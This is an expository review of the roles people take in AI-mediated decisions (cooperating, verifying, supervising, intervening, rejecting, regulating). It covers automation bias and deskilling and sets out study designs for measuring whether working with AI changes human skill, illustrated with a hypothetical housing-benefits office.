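# Human roles in AI-mediated decisions and their effect on skills

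## What changes for a person when AI enters a decision

AI systems are now part of many decisions that people used to make alone, such as which applicants to interview or whether a change to a program is safe to release. A person usually stays involved, and may form the judgment with the system, check its output, watch it run, take over when it fails, set it aside or write the rules it works under. These roles require different abilities. Doing one of them for years may make a person more or less skilled, and more or less inclined to follow the system when it is wrong.

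A software developer used to change a program by working out the change, writing the code and fixing whatever broke. With a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, she describes what she wants, approves the agent's steps when it asks for permission, and reads the result. She is still responsible for the code, but most of her work is now checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects early evidence on how developers check an agent's work. Experienced developers tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for parts of a program. Repeated requests for approval also tire people, who then stop paying close attention to what they approve.

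The developer stands to lose agency, here meaning only the ability to form a judgment and have it affect the outcome. Forming a judgment takes knowledge of the field, information about the case and time. Affecting the outcome takes authority and a practical way to change what happens next. A reviewer may be able to veto every release but unable to tell a good one from a bad one, or she may see a fault but have nobody to report it to. The European Union's AI Act requires that oversight of high-risk systems be assigned to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI performs the routine work.

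Agency also includes choosing which tasks to give to AI. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI (systems that produce text and other content on request), describes participants who gave tasks to the system with little deliberate choice. Some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without it. These are the recruiters' own accounts, so they are better evidence of lost confidence than of lost ability.

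### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The concern is much older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants that run under automatic control most of the time, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Researchers on AI oversight still start from this paper.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators also have to check that the automatic control is working and take over if it is not.

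Taking over from an automated system requires skills that routine work used to maintain. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few adjustments, and the output rises smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The fine timing needed for a smooth change deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching the controls may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant deteriorates too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying something and seeing the result, which Bainbridge thought classroom teaching could not replace. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to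 step in suddenly has no time to do this.

The plant employs the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Unusual conditions call for unusual actions, so the operator should then be more skilled and less burdened than average, but after a long period of watching is likely to be neither.

Bainbridge thought it impossible for an operator to stay ready by watching attentively. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant installed it to make those decisions better or faster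 than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

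Bainbridge built her argument from earlier studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. In one of the paper's few first-hand observations, managers at a plant had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, since without it the job is boring but carries great responsibility. She also acknowledged limits to her argument. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and a process that can be shut down simply and cheaply can shut down automatically, so nobody has to rescue it.

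Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. An agent's overseer is worse off than the plant operator in one way, because the operator could at least compare a reading with a target value, while AI-written text or code often has no single correct version to check against. But many of today's reviewers are under less time pressure, since much of their work can wait an hour, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

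### Deferring, not attending and not being able

Automation bias means following an automated aid when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. A doctor who removes harmless tissue because the software marked it commits an error of commission. If the lack of a mark leads her to miss a growth she would have spotted on her own, she commits an error of omission and may never learn of it.

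A different fault, complacency, is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A person who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may therefore be using her attention sensibly.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency. They found automation bias in beginners and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention, and simple practice did not cure it. They regard the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful, though the overlap is a reason not to make it too sharp. Gan and Gan distinguish both from a third condition, in which the reviewer's competence has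 deteriorated.

A faulty change to a program could get past both an automated checker and the human reviewer in several ways.

- She read the code, had a doubt, and dropped it because the checker had found nothing. She deferred. Lessons in spotting faults will not help much, because she did spot this one, and a general warning about automation bias has a poor record. Asking her to record her own verdict before she sees the checker's is more promising: Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.
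- She barely looked, because it was the fortieth approval of the morning and she had other work open. She needs fewer simultaneous tasks, shorter turns at reviewing, or time to catch up on what the system has been doing.
- She read the code carefully and saw nothing wrong with it. Extra time and a stronger veto would make no difference, since she can no longer recognise this kind of fault, or never could. Only practice and training address that.

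A reviewer who misses a fault may have deferred to the checker, not looked, or lacked the skill to find it. An organisation cannot tell which from the missed fault alone. It can test for a lack of skill by giving the reviewer a similar change to review without the checker and with enough time. A reviewer who merely deferred or did not look will probably find the fault this time.

The conditions can also lead to one another. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of skill to a habit of deferring to AI. They argue that handing a task to the system may be reasonable and even efficient each time, but that doing so repeatedly erodes the skill.

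### Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling

Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice. The word is also used in other ways, which causes some confusion. Bainbridge applied it to jobs, so a job reduced to monitoring is deskilled even if the person doing it has lost no skill. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a definition under which deskilling occurs as soon as clinicians have fewer opportunities to use a skill. Having fewer opportunities is a likely cause of skill loss, but a person can go some time with little practice and still perform well.

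The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it, compared with 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to interpreting this drop as a loss of skill. The study was observational, it covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.

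Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work through which the person would have learned it. Tsim and colleagues mention a resident, a doctor in specialist training, who submitted a flawless AI-generated note on a patient but struggled to explain its reasoning. Clinical evidence goes about as far as anecdotes like this, and they state that direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees does not yet exist. Never-skilling is hard to measure partly because a trainee who never learned a skill has no earlier, better test score to compare against, as a doctor who lost the skill would.

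Never-skilling is not always harmful, either. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do the same operations without it, and they do not need to. Whether never-skilling does harm depends on whether anyone will one day have to do the task without the tool, and this has to be judged separately for each skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that a clinician with long general experience may have only a weak mental pattern for a particular illness, which makes her close to a learner when dealing with it.

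A related term, mis-skilling, refers to learning something wrong from the system. Tsim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students given misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students given no explanation.

Upskilling means improving an existing skill or gaining a new one by working with the AI. Some of the recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* used ChatGPT to learn on the job; one gave it job descriptions, partly to avoid mispronouncing the technologies in them. Better results with the AI available, known as assisted performance, are not enough to show upskilling, because unaided performance may rise, fall or stay the same. However, some new skills are specific to working with the AI. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible shift in doctors' core competence from memorising facts to validating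 the system's output, and a test without the system would miss most of that new competence.

### Why unused skills fade

Bainbridge explained skill loss by arguing that recall depends on frequent use and working knowledge depends on feedback. Research on training supports the general point that skills fade when people stop using them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the later average score minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). A *d* of −1 means that the average fell by one standard deviation.

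Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve mental operations, problem solving and decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the gap would have ranked at about the 13th percentile of the newly trained group on a cognitive task and the 23rd on a physical one. The difference between scoring methods was larger. The loss was 1.00 where researchers measured accuracy and 0.32 where they measured speed, although the speed figure comes from only 637 of the 8,719 participants. Judging a case or checking a document is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so it belongs to the category with the larger loss in both comparisons.

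Cognitive skills might be expected to last because people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues counted such rehearsal as practice and excluded studies that involved it, so their figures cover only skills that people had not exercised, even mentally. By that definition, a doctor who works out her own diagnosis before looking at the system's is still practising.

The review has weaker evidence on how quickly skills fade. Losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged −1.52 after gaps of one to two weeks, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.27 after more than a year, though the last figure rests on only three results. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis, drew on 1,344 effect sizes and treated time as a continuous quantity. It estimated that people lose half of the accuracy they gained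 in training after about 6.5 months without use, and half of the speed after about 13 months. However, it covers procedures with a physical component and gives no rate for pure judgment.

Both analyses are mainly about skills that people stop using, whereas AI usually takes over part of a task. A doctor who reviews AI-drafted diagnoses still sees symptoms and test results, and she still has to recognise a wrong answer. Recognition may hold up slightly better than recall, since Arthur and colleagues found changes of −0.85 on recognition tests and −0.96 on recall tests. But she may no longer produce any diagnoses without a draft, in which case she gets no practice at that part of her skill.

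## Six human roles and other ways of classifying them

Two doctors with the same training and diagnostic software may get very different practice if one only reviews the software's drafts and the other works out each diagnosis with the software before any draft exists. They work in different configurations. A configuration sets what the person does, what the AI does, and whose contribution settles the decision.

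Three questions are enough to place a person in most configurations.

- Who forms the first judgment on a case?
- Must a person act before the decision takes effect? A decision takes effect when something happens because of it, such as a letter going out or a program going live.
- Does the person work on single cases, or on the rules that apply to all of them?

| Role | What the person does | Who forms the first judgment? | Must a person act for the decision to take effect? | Cases or rules? |
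|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Contributes to the judgment, as the AI does, while it is still open | The person, or the person and the AI together | Yes | Cases |
| Verifying | Passes or refuses a complete output before it takes effect | The AI | Yes | Cases |
| Supervising | Watches a system that acts without approval of each case | The AI | No | Cases, usually many at once |
| Intervening | Corrects, stops or takes over from a system that is already acting | The AI | No, the system carries on unless the person acts | Cases |
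| Rejecting | Sets aside the AI's output in one case, or declines to use the system at all | The AI, or the person alone if she never uses the system | Yes, somebody now has to decide without the output | Cases |
| Regulating | Sets rules, limits and thresholds for the system and decides no single case | The AI, or whoever the rules assign | Not the regulator | Rules |

The answers to all three questions are the same for supervising and intervening. Supervising is an ongoing duty, and a supervisor intervenes when something goes wrong. The two roles have separate definitions because noticing a fault takes different abilities from doing the work by hand.

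Rejecting overlaps with verifying, since a verifier who refuses a draft has rejected it. Rejecting and intervening differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An output waiting for approval does not take effect, whereas a system that is already acting continues to act.

These are working definitions, and researchers have not agreed on a common list. Wang, Boell and colleagues (2023), in *Human Agency in AI Configurations Supporting Organizational Decision-making*, reviewed the literature and found it fragmented, both on what people contribute and on how organisations can build AI into their decisions. They identified six types of human agency and arranged six configurations in a matrix. Their list does not necessarily match the six roles above, which are based only on the three questions.

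### The roles in a benefits office

A hypothetical city office decides 1,000 applications for a housing allowance each month. Applicants send a form, payslips and a rental contract, and the office awards or refuses the allowance. In a full audit, two senior officers rework the file from the beginning, phone the employer and the landlord, and settle whether the applicant was entitled to the allowance. Auditing every file would take too long, but the office can always find out whether a particular decision was wrong. Many other decisions can't be checked this way. For example, an employer rarely learns how the job applicants it turned away would have done.

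One of the applicants is a warehouse worker who received three months of back pay in March. His March payslip puts him above the income limit, but his normal wage does not, and he is entitled to the allowance.

**Cooperating.** The officer opens a file that contains no decision yet. The software lists the applicant's income by month and marks March as unusual. She finds a note from the employer about back pay, asks the software to recalculate without it, and awards the allowance. She would also be cooperating if she wrote down a provisional answer before consulting the software, as long as she could still change it.

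**Verifying.** The software has read the file and drafted a refusal letter for the officer to approve. She starts from a draft that treats the back pay as salary, and has to discover the mistake herself.

**Supervising.** The software sends the refusal. The officer watches a screen showing the day's awards and refusals, and she can open any file. One wrong refusal is unlikely to show up in the totals.

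**Intervening.** A large employer settles a pay dispute, forty of its workers apply in the same week, and the number of refusals rises sharply. The officer stops the outgoing letters, reverses the refusals already sent, and decides the remaining applications by hand until somebody corrects the software.

**Rejecting.** An officer who receives the drafted refusal sets it aside and decides the application on her own. Another officer has stopped using the software for applicants with irregular incomes because she thinks it handles their cases badly. The office might decline to use the software at all.

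**Regulating.** A manager who will never see the warehouse worker's file decides that the software may send awards without approval, that every refusal must go to an officer, and that one unusually high month doesn't count as regular income. After reading last month's audits, she changes the definition of "unusually high".

No role guarantees a correct decision. An officer may reject a correct draft, or cooperate with the AI and still make the wrong award.

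Cooperating and verifying are the hardest roles to tell apart in practice. Suppose an officer asks the software for a decision as soon as she opens the file, then spends half an hour reworking it. Although she contributes a great deal, under the definitions she is verifying, because she saw a complete answer before she had formed any view.

### The step from approval to veto

Engineers have long classified automation by how much the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides a task into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The scale for selecting a decision has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no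 help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 10 it decides everything without involving the person.

The stages distinguish cases that the six roles group together. In one benefits office the software might only read the figures off the payslips, while in another it might also calculate the applicant's average income and flag the doubtful month. Officers in both offices cooperate with the software, but only those in the first still practise the calculation. Identifying which skill is at risk therefore requires knowing the stage as well as the role. But the scale has no level for the manager who writes the rules, because it grades how work is divided between a computer and its operator.

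Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the scale treats the very large step from level 5 to level 6 as just another increment. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless she vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux compare the approval to a gate and the veto to a switch. If the benefits officer falls ill, the letters pile up at level 5 but all go out at level 6.

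They call a human contribution constitutive when the process cannot produce an effective decision without it, and corrective when the process produces decisions by default but a person can prevent, change or override them. They use this distinction to fix the meanings of two loose terms, defining a human "in the loop" as constitutive and a human "on the loop" as corrective. Computer scientists have used "in the loop" for people as different as an annotator who labels training examples on request and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

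The second question in the table makes the same distinction. Cooperating and verifying are constitutive, while supervising and intervening are corrective. Baum and Laux also divide corrective involvement by when it happens. A person may watch in real time and step in at once, or review past decisions periodically and change how the system behaves. She may also set limits before the system operates. They call this anticipatory, and it is close to regulating. They require that she be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. Otherwise she is designing the system, and her involvement ends when it goes into service. The manager in the benefits office meets this condition because she reads the audits and changes her definition.

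One of the classifications seems to conflict with the test used to assign the roles. A reviewer who looks through decisions in batches before they take effect is classified as having a delayed corrective role. But if no decision can take effect until she releases the batch, she is as necessary as someone who approves decisions one at a time. The classification works only if the batch would take effect on schedule without her.

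The causal distinction puts cooperating and verifying together, although they may affect skill very differently. To capture how people think with a system, Baum and Laux add a second distinction, between complementary and hybrid intelligence. Intelligence is complementary when the person could in principle have formed the same judgment independently, as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case. It is hybrid when the person could not have done so, as when a surgeon sees the boundaries of tissue only through an augmented-reality display. The distinction is one of degree, and a person's position may change over time. In one of their examples, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that its predictions reshape her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override an alert, but her judgment now comes partly from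 the system she is supposed to be checking.

The table would classify this clinician and a new colleague the same way. A role specifies a person's place in the process, but how independent they are of the system has to be determined separately.

### Levels for AI agents and for tasks

Classifications written for AI agents often start from the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capabilities. To illustrate, they describe how one agent with fixed tools would handle the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI at five levels of autonomy.

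At the first level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. A *collaborator* shares the plan and the work with the agent, and can edit what it produces or take over. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but may be unable to take control or edit freely. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

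The scheme divides cooperation more finely than the six roles do. Operators and collaborators both cooperate, but an operator does all the long-term planning and a collaborator does only part of it. A consultant is somewhere between cooperating and verifying, because the agent makes the first plan but the consultant helps shape the work as it proceeds.

Feng and colleagues' approver does less than a verifier. In the benefits office, a verifier checks every letter before it goes out, whereas an approver would see only those that a rule or the agent had flagged. An observer is a supervisor who can intervene only by switching the system off. To save the warehouse worker from a wrong refusal, she would have to switch it off for every other applicant too.

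The approver is also partly a regulator, because she can specify in advance which actions will need her permission. Regulating is not a separate role in the scheme. That makes sense for one user with one research request, but in an organisation the person who lists those actions is often not the person who answers the agent's questions.

Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, a user adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The involvement it needed determines its level. Their main argument is that autonomy is separate from capability, but this test partly measures capability, because an agent that succeeds with less help is more capable. The test also finds only the least involvement an agent needs, and a developer may have good reasons to design in more.

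Different schemes can also use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents Feng and colleagues' scheme alongside an earlier one that names the AI's role instead of the user's. In the earlier scheme, the "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme, it is a person working with an agent that takes the initiative. Two departments that both report working at "consultant level" could therefore be describing nearly opposite arrangements.

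*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) classifies tasks by how much human involvement they need, using a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input for the best results. At H3 the human and the agent work as equal partners and outperform either one alone. At H4 the agent cannot complete the task successfully without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not inherently better.

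They used the scale to survey 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks. H3 was the level workers chose most often in 45.2% of the occupations. This may reflect what workers think the work requires as much as what they would like, because the survey asked how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively. A separate question asked how much they wanted AI to do the whole task for them. The experts, who rated what current systems made feasible, agreed with each other only moderately, with a score of 0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

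Because the scale applies to tasks, an organisation can use it before choosing or buying a system, which is difficult with the role-based schemes. But the levels combine the amount of human input with its effect on the result, so a partnership between equals that does worse than the AI alone fits no level. The officer who verifies refusal letters is also hard to place. She may contribute one click per letter, which looks like H2, but no letter can go out without that click, which looks more like H4.

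*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies the scale, previously used for survey answers, to 250,000 actual conversations with AI, and adds an option for conversations where the level of human control is impossible to judge. This gets closer to what people do than a survey can. But when a conversation ends with the AI's answer, the transcript doesn't show whether the person checked it, rewrote it or sent it on unread.

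### Who decides and who has to answer for it

None of the schemes so far covers who takes the blame for a bad decision. *Reconceptualising Human-AI Collaboration* (Chen, Amrollahi and Yue, 2025) reviews research from leading information systems journals using delegation theory, a theory of how one party hands work to another. It combines this theory with Parasuraman's taxonomy and identifies three configurations, each with a paradox.

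- *Augmentative* systems are supposed to reduce mental effort, but people have to work through the material that makes the system transparent and interpretable, so the effort may increase. Chen and colleagues call this the overhead paradox.
- *Co-adaptive* systems promise that person and machine will learn from each other. In practice the person assesses the machine and the machine never assesses the person, which they call assessment asymmetry.
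- In *delegative* configurations people remain formally responsible for decisions they can neither understand nor control. This is phantom accountability.

The paradoxes cover drawbacks that a table of roles leaves out. For example, two officers may both verify letters, but one gets a short draft and the other gets a draft with six pages of reasons. The longer explanation might help the second officer find the back pay, or reading it might take up the time she needed to find it. However, the three configurations are less detailed than the six roles. An office that has delegated its decisions may have a supervisor, a regulator, both or neither, and these arrangements call for very different skills.

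Chen and colleagues also recommend thinking of collaboration as movement through changing forms of delegation, rather than looking for the best fixed configuration. This is a fair objection to reading any table of roles as a list of job titles, because an officer may cooperate with an AI on a difficult file and verify routine letters on the same day.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers and found a form of phantom accountability. They named the AI's roles rather than the people's. In healthcare, the AI was an assistant, and doctors made the final decision. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or denied loans through automated underwriting, and bankers had to explain the outcome to customers. In management, it was a manager that directed work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action. Lee and colleagues call it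 accountability-authority asymmetry when workers must answer for a decision the system has made.

A banker who only passes on a denial has none of the six roles. She doesn't help form the judgment and has no power to approve, stop or change it. An organisation could easily count her as human involvement because she is the person the customer talks to. The interviews show that such positions exist, but they cannot separate the effects of the AI's role from those of the industry, because each role was drawn from a different field, with five or six people from each.

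### Hard cases

**A reviewer who approves everything.** An officer receives 50 draft letters a day and has approved every one for a year. Her role is still verifying, because no letter goes out without her approval. Baum and Laux likewise treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. They add that clicking "approve" without real judgment is not enough for oversight, which by their definition requires the person to be prepared and in a position to substantially reduce the risks.

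Her approval rate does not prove that she is careless, because a careful reviewer would also have approved every draft if all of them had been correct. An audit of some of the benefits office's approved letters would show whether she had missed any errors.

A supervisor who never intervenes presents a similar puzzle, since the decisions come out as they would have without her. Baum and Laux answer that watching still counts if she *would* have stopped a faulty decision. That depends on her attention and skill, and a long period without interventions gives no evidence of either.

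One person can have more than one role, because a role is defined in relation to a particular decision. Under the manager's rules, the software sends awards by itself and passes refusals to an officer. If the same officer also watches the totals for awards, she verifies refusals and supervises awards. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes but chooses its own route. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, although she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

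The two roles are hard to combine, because an officer who approves refusals all week and then reviews the week's statistics is partly checking her own work. Baum and Laux suggest giving the review of overall patterns to somebody independent. If that is impossible, they suggest that the system show the person doing both where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

**A nominal role that differs from the actual one.** The office's handbook describes the software's output as advice and says that officers decide. But an officer who departs from the advice has to write a justification and answer her team leader's questions, while colleagues who follow it finish earlier, so she has good reasons not to use her right to reject it. Lee and colleagues found in interviews with managers and staff that formal oversight, workplace norms or peers' expectations could turn a recommendation into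 the expected course. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI (2026)* argues that many employees will dare to set aside an AI result only if the organisation's practices protect or even encourage that choice.

The role an officer has in practice is the one that affects her skill, so the three questions have to be answered by looking at what officers actually do. The order in which an officer opens documents shows whether she forms a view before she sees the software's answer. If letters go out on a day when nobody is at work, they don't need approval. The last few cases in which an officer disagreed with the software show whether she had a say in the decision. She did if she changed the outcome, but if the original letter went out anyway, she was in the same position as the banker, even if the handbook gave her a different role.

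## How to measure whether a role has changed a person's skill

After a year of verifying drafts, the officers in the benefits office may have become better or worse at deciding applications. The office can't tell which from its own records, because they show how well officers and software do together. If 95% of the drafts are correct, an officer who approves every draft without reading it is right 95% of the time, however little she knows about housing allowances. Her record also improves if the supplier improves the software.

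The office has to test what its officers can do without the software. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a test for people who check factual claims with AI, and most of it applies to other kinds of judgment. After a delay, people judge new cases without AI. The researcher then compares the results of those who had worked with AI to the results of a stated group who had done something else.

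The test cases have to be new because people may remember the answers to old ones. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, questioned students 48 hours later about tasks they had already completed, which tests memory more than the ability to program something else. Cases can also be more or less new. An officer who has learned to spot back pay will probably spot it in another warehouse worker's file. A self-employed applicant with one very good month is a harder test, because the officer has to apply the same idea to unfamiliar documents. Trattner recommends grouping test cases by how closely they resemble the practised ones.

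"Without AI" needs defining as well. An officer who may consult the handbook and phone the employer is working without AI, but she is using different abilities from an officer who answers from memory. The delay allows time for effects that wear off quickly, such as tiredness or a method still fresh in the mind. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, but warns that a test after one week cannot show that an effect lasts for months.

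### The Epistemic Transfer Effect and Tool-Removal Cost

Trattner defines two quantities that people easily confuse. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference in later unaided performance between two kinds of earlier practice:

ETE(c, k) = E[ Y_later(c) − Y_later(k) ]

Here c is the practice under study, such as a month of verifying drafts, and k is the alternative, such as a month of deciding applications by hand. Y_later is 1 if a person gets a new case right in the later test and 0 if not. E is the average over people and cases. Nobody can do both kinds of practice from the same starting point, so researchers randomly assign people to c or k and subtract one group's average from the other's. Trattner's full formula also fixes the delay, the similarity of the cases, the other resources people may use and any tests they take in between.

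Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the immediate difference between having the tool and lacking it, for people who have all had the same practice:

TRC(c) = E[ Y_now(c, with the tool) − Y_now(c, without the tool) ]

To measure whether a role has changed a person's skill, the researcher decides at random whether the tool is available for each case, because a fixed order can distort the results. In a study that Trattner uses as an illustration, people judged four claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. But the unaided claims always came last, so the drop may also reflect tiredness or practice.

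Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits office hires 300 new officers and randomly divides them into three groups. For a month, one group decides applications with the software, another decides them by hand, and the third answers the phones. At the end of the month, the software group gets 90% of new cases right with the software and 65% without it, so its TRC is 25 percentage points. Two weeks later, everyone takes a test without the software. The software group and the manual group both score 66%, so the ETE against manual practice is zero.

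A drop of 25 points isn't evidence of lost skill, because a loss is a change over time and both scores come from the same week. The drop only shows that the software is better at the task than the officers are. Officers who had never used it might gain just as much from it, and a better version would increase the TRC even if nobody's skill changed. In this example, the first group learned as much as the group that worked by hand. Trattner calls this combination "verification on loan" and acknowledges that the word "cost" in Tool-Removal Cost is misleading.

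The office would also need good evidence that the ETE is close to zero, because a small study can miss a real difference. Trattner therefore asks researchers to choose in advance a margin small enough to ignore, and to call two groups equivalent only if the whole range of uncertainty about their difference lies within it. The study with the fixed order did not pass this test. Its researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to three kinds of practice at checking health claims, and 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge sixteen new claims without AI. One group had practised with an AI that gave its verdict first, and another had seen the evidence and made a judgment before the verdict appeared. The results did not establish a difference between these two groups, but they also did not rule out one of more than five percentage points.

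### Compared with what?

The officers who answered the phones scored 54% in the later test. Compared with them, the software group has an ETE of +12 points rather than zero. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what the officers would otherwise have done. Manual practice is the right comparison if they would have decided applications by hand, but the phone group is more relevant if they would have been given other work.

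Even together, the two comparisons cannot show whether anyone has lost a skill. The next invented example gives the percentage of new cases that officers decide correctly without AI, before and after a year of different work.

| | Before | After a year with AI | After a year by hand | After a year of other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New officers | 54 | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| Experienced officers | 80 | 74 | 80 | 68 |

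In both rows, the officers who worked with AI end up 6 points below those who worked by hand and 6 points above those who did other work. Both ETEs are therefore the same for new and experienced officers. But only the experienced officers were deskilled, losing 6 points. The new officers gained 6 points, though they learned less than they could have. Distinguishing deskilling from reduced learning requires an earlier score on a test of the same difficulty. The colonoscopy study had earlier scores but no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI.

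A published finding can sound like harm or benefit depending on the comparison. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports on a three-month study in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while students who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64%. Asking at will was clearly worse, but both groups improved, and comparing them doesn't show how either would have done without AI.

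In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people randomly assigned to practise writing with an AI tool improved more, on a test one day later, than people who practised without it. The benefit may come from seeing a good example. In another experiment, reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), participants who only read an AI-written cover letter, without practising, wrote as well as those who had practised with the tool. Without the reading-only group, researchers could easily have attributed the benefit to practice.

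### Fractions and giving up

Three experiments from 2026 tested people shortly after they had used AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 Americans online and randomly assigned 191 of them to solve twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant, while the other 163 worked alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

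Participants who had had access to the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Since every problem was solved, skipped or answered wrong, the 17-point gap consists of 9 points of extra skips and 8 points of extra wrong answers. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. But skipping probably also reflects ability, since someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions has little reason to guess.

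The first experiment also seems to have exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could solve three by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so the group without AI probably lost more of its weakest members.

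A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by screening them on three easy problems before anyone had access to AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with 201 people, those who had had access to AI answered 76% of the later questions correctly and the others answered 89%. The difference in skipping was significant again.

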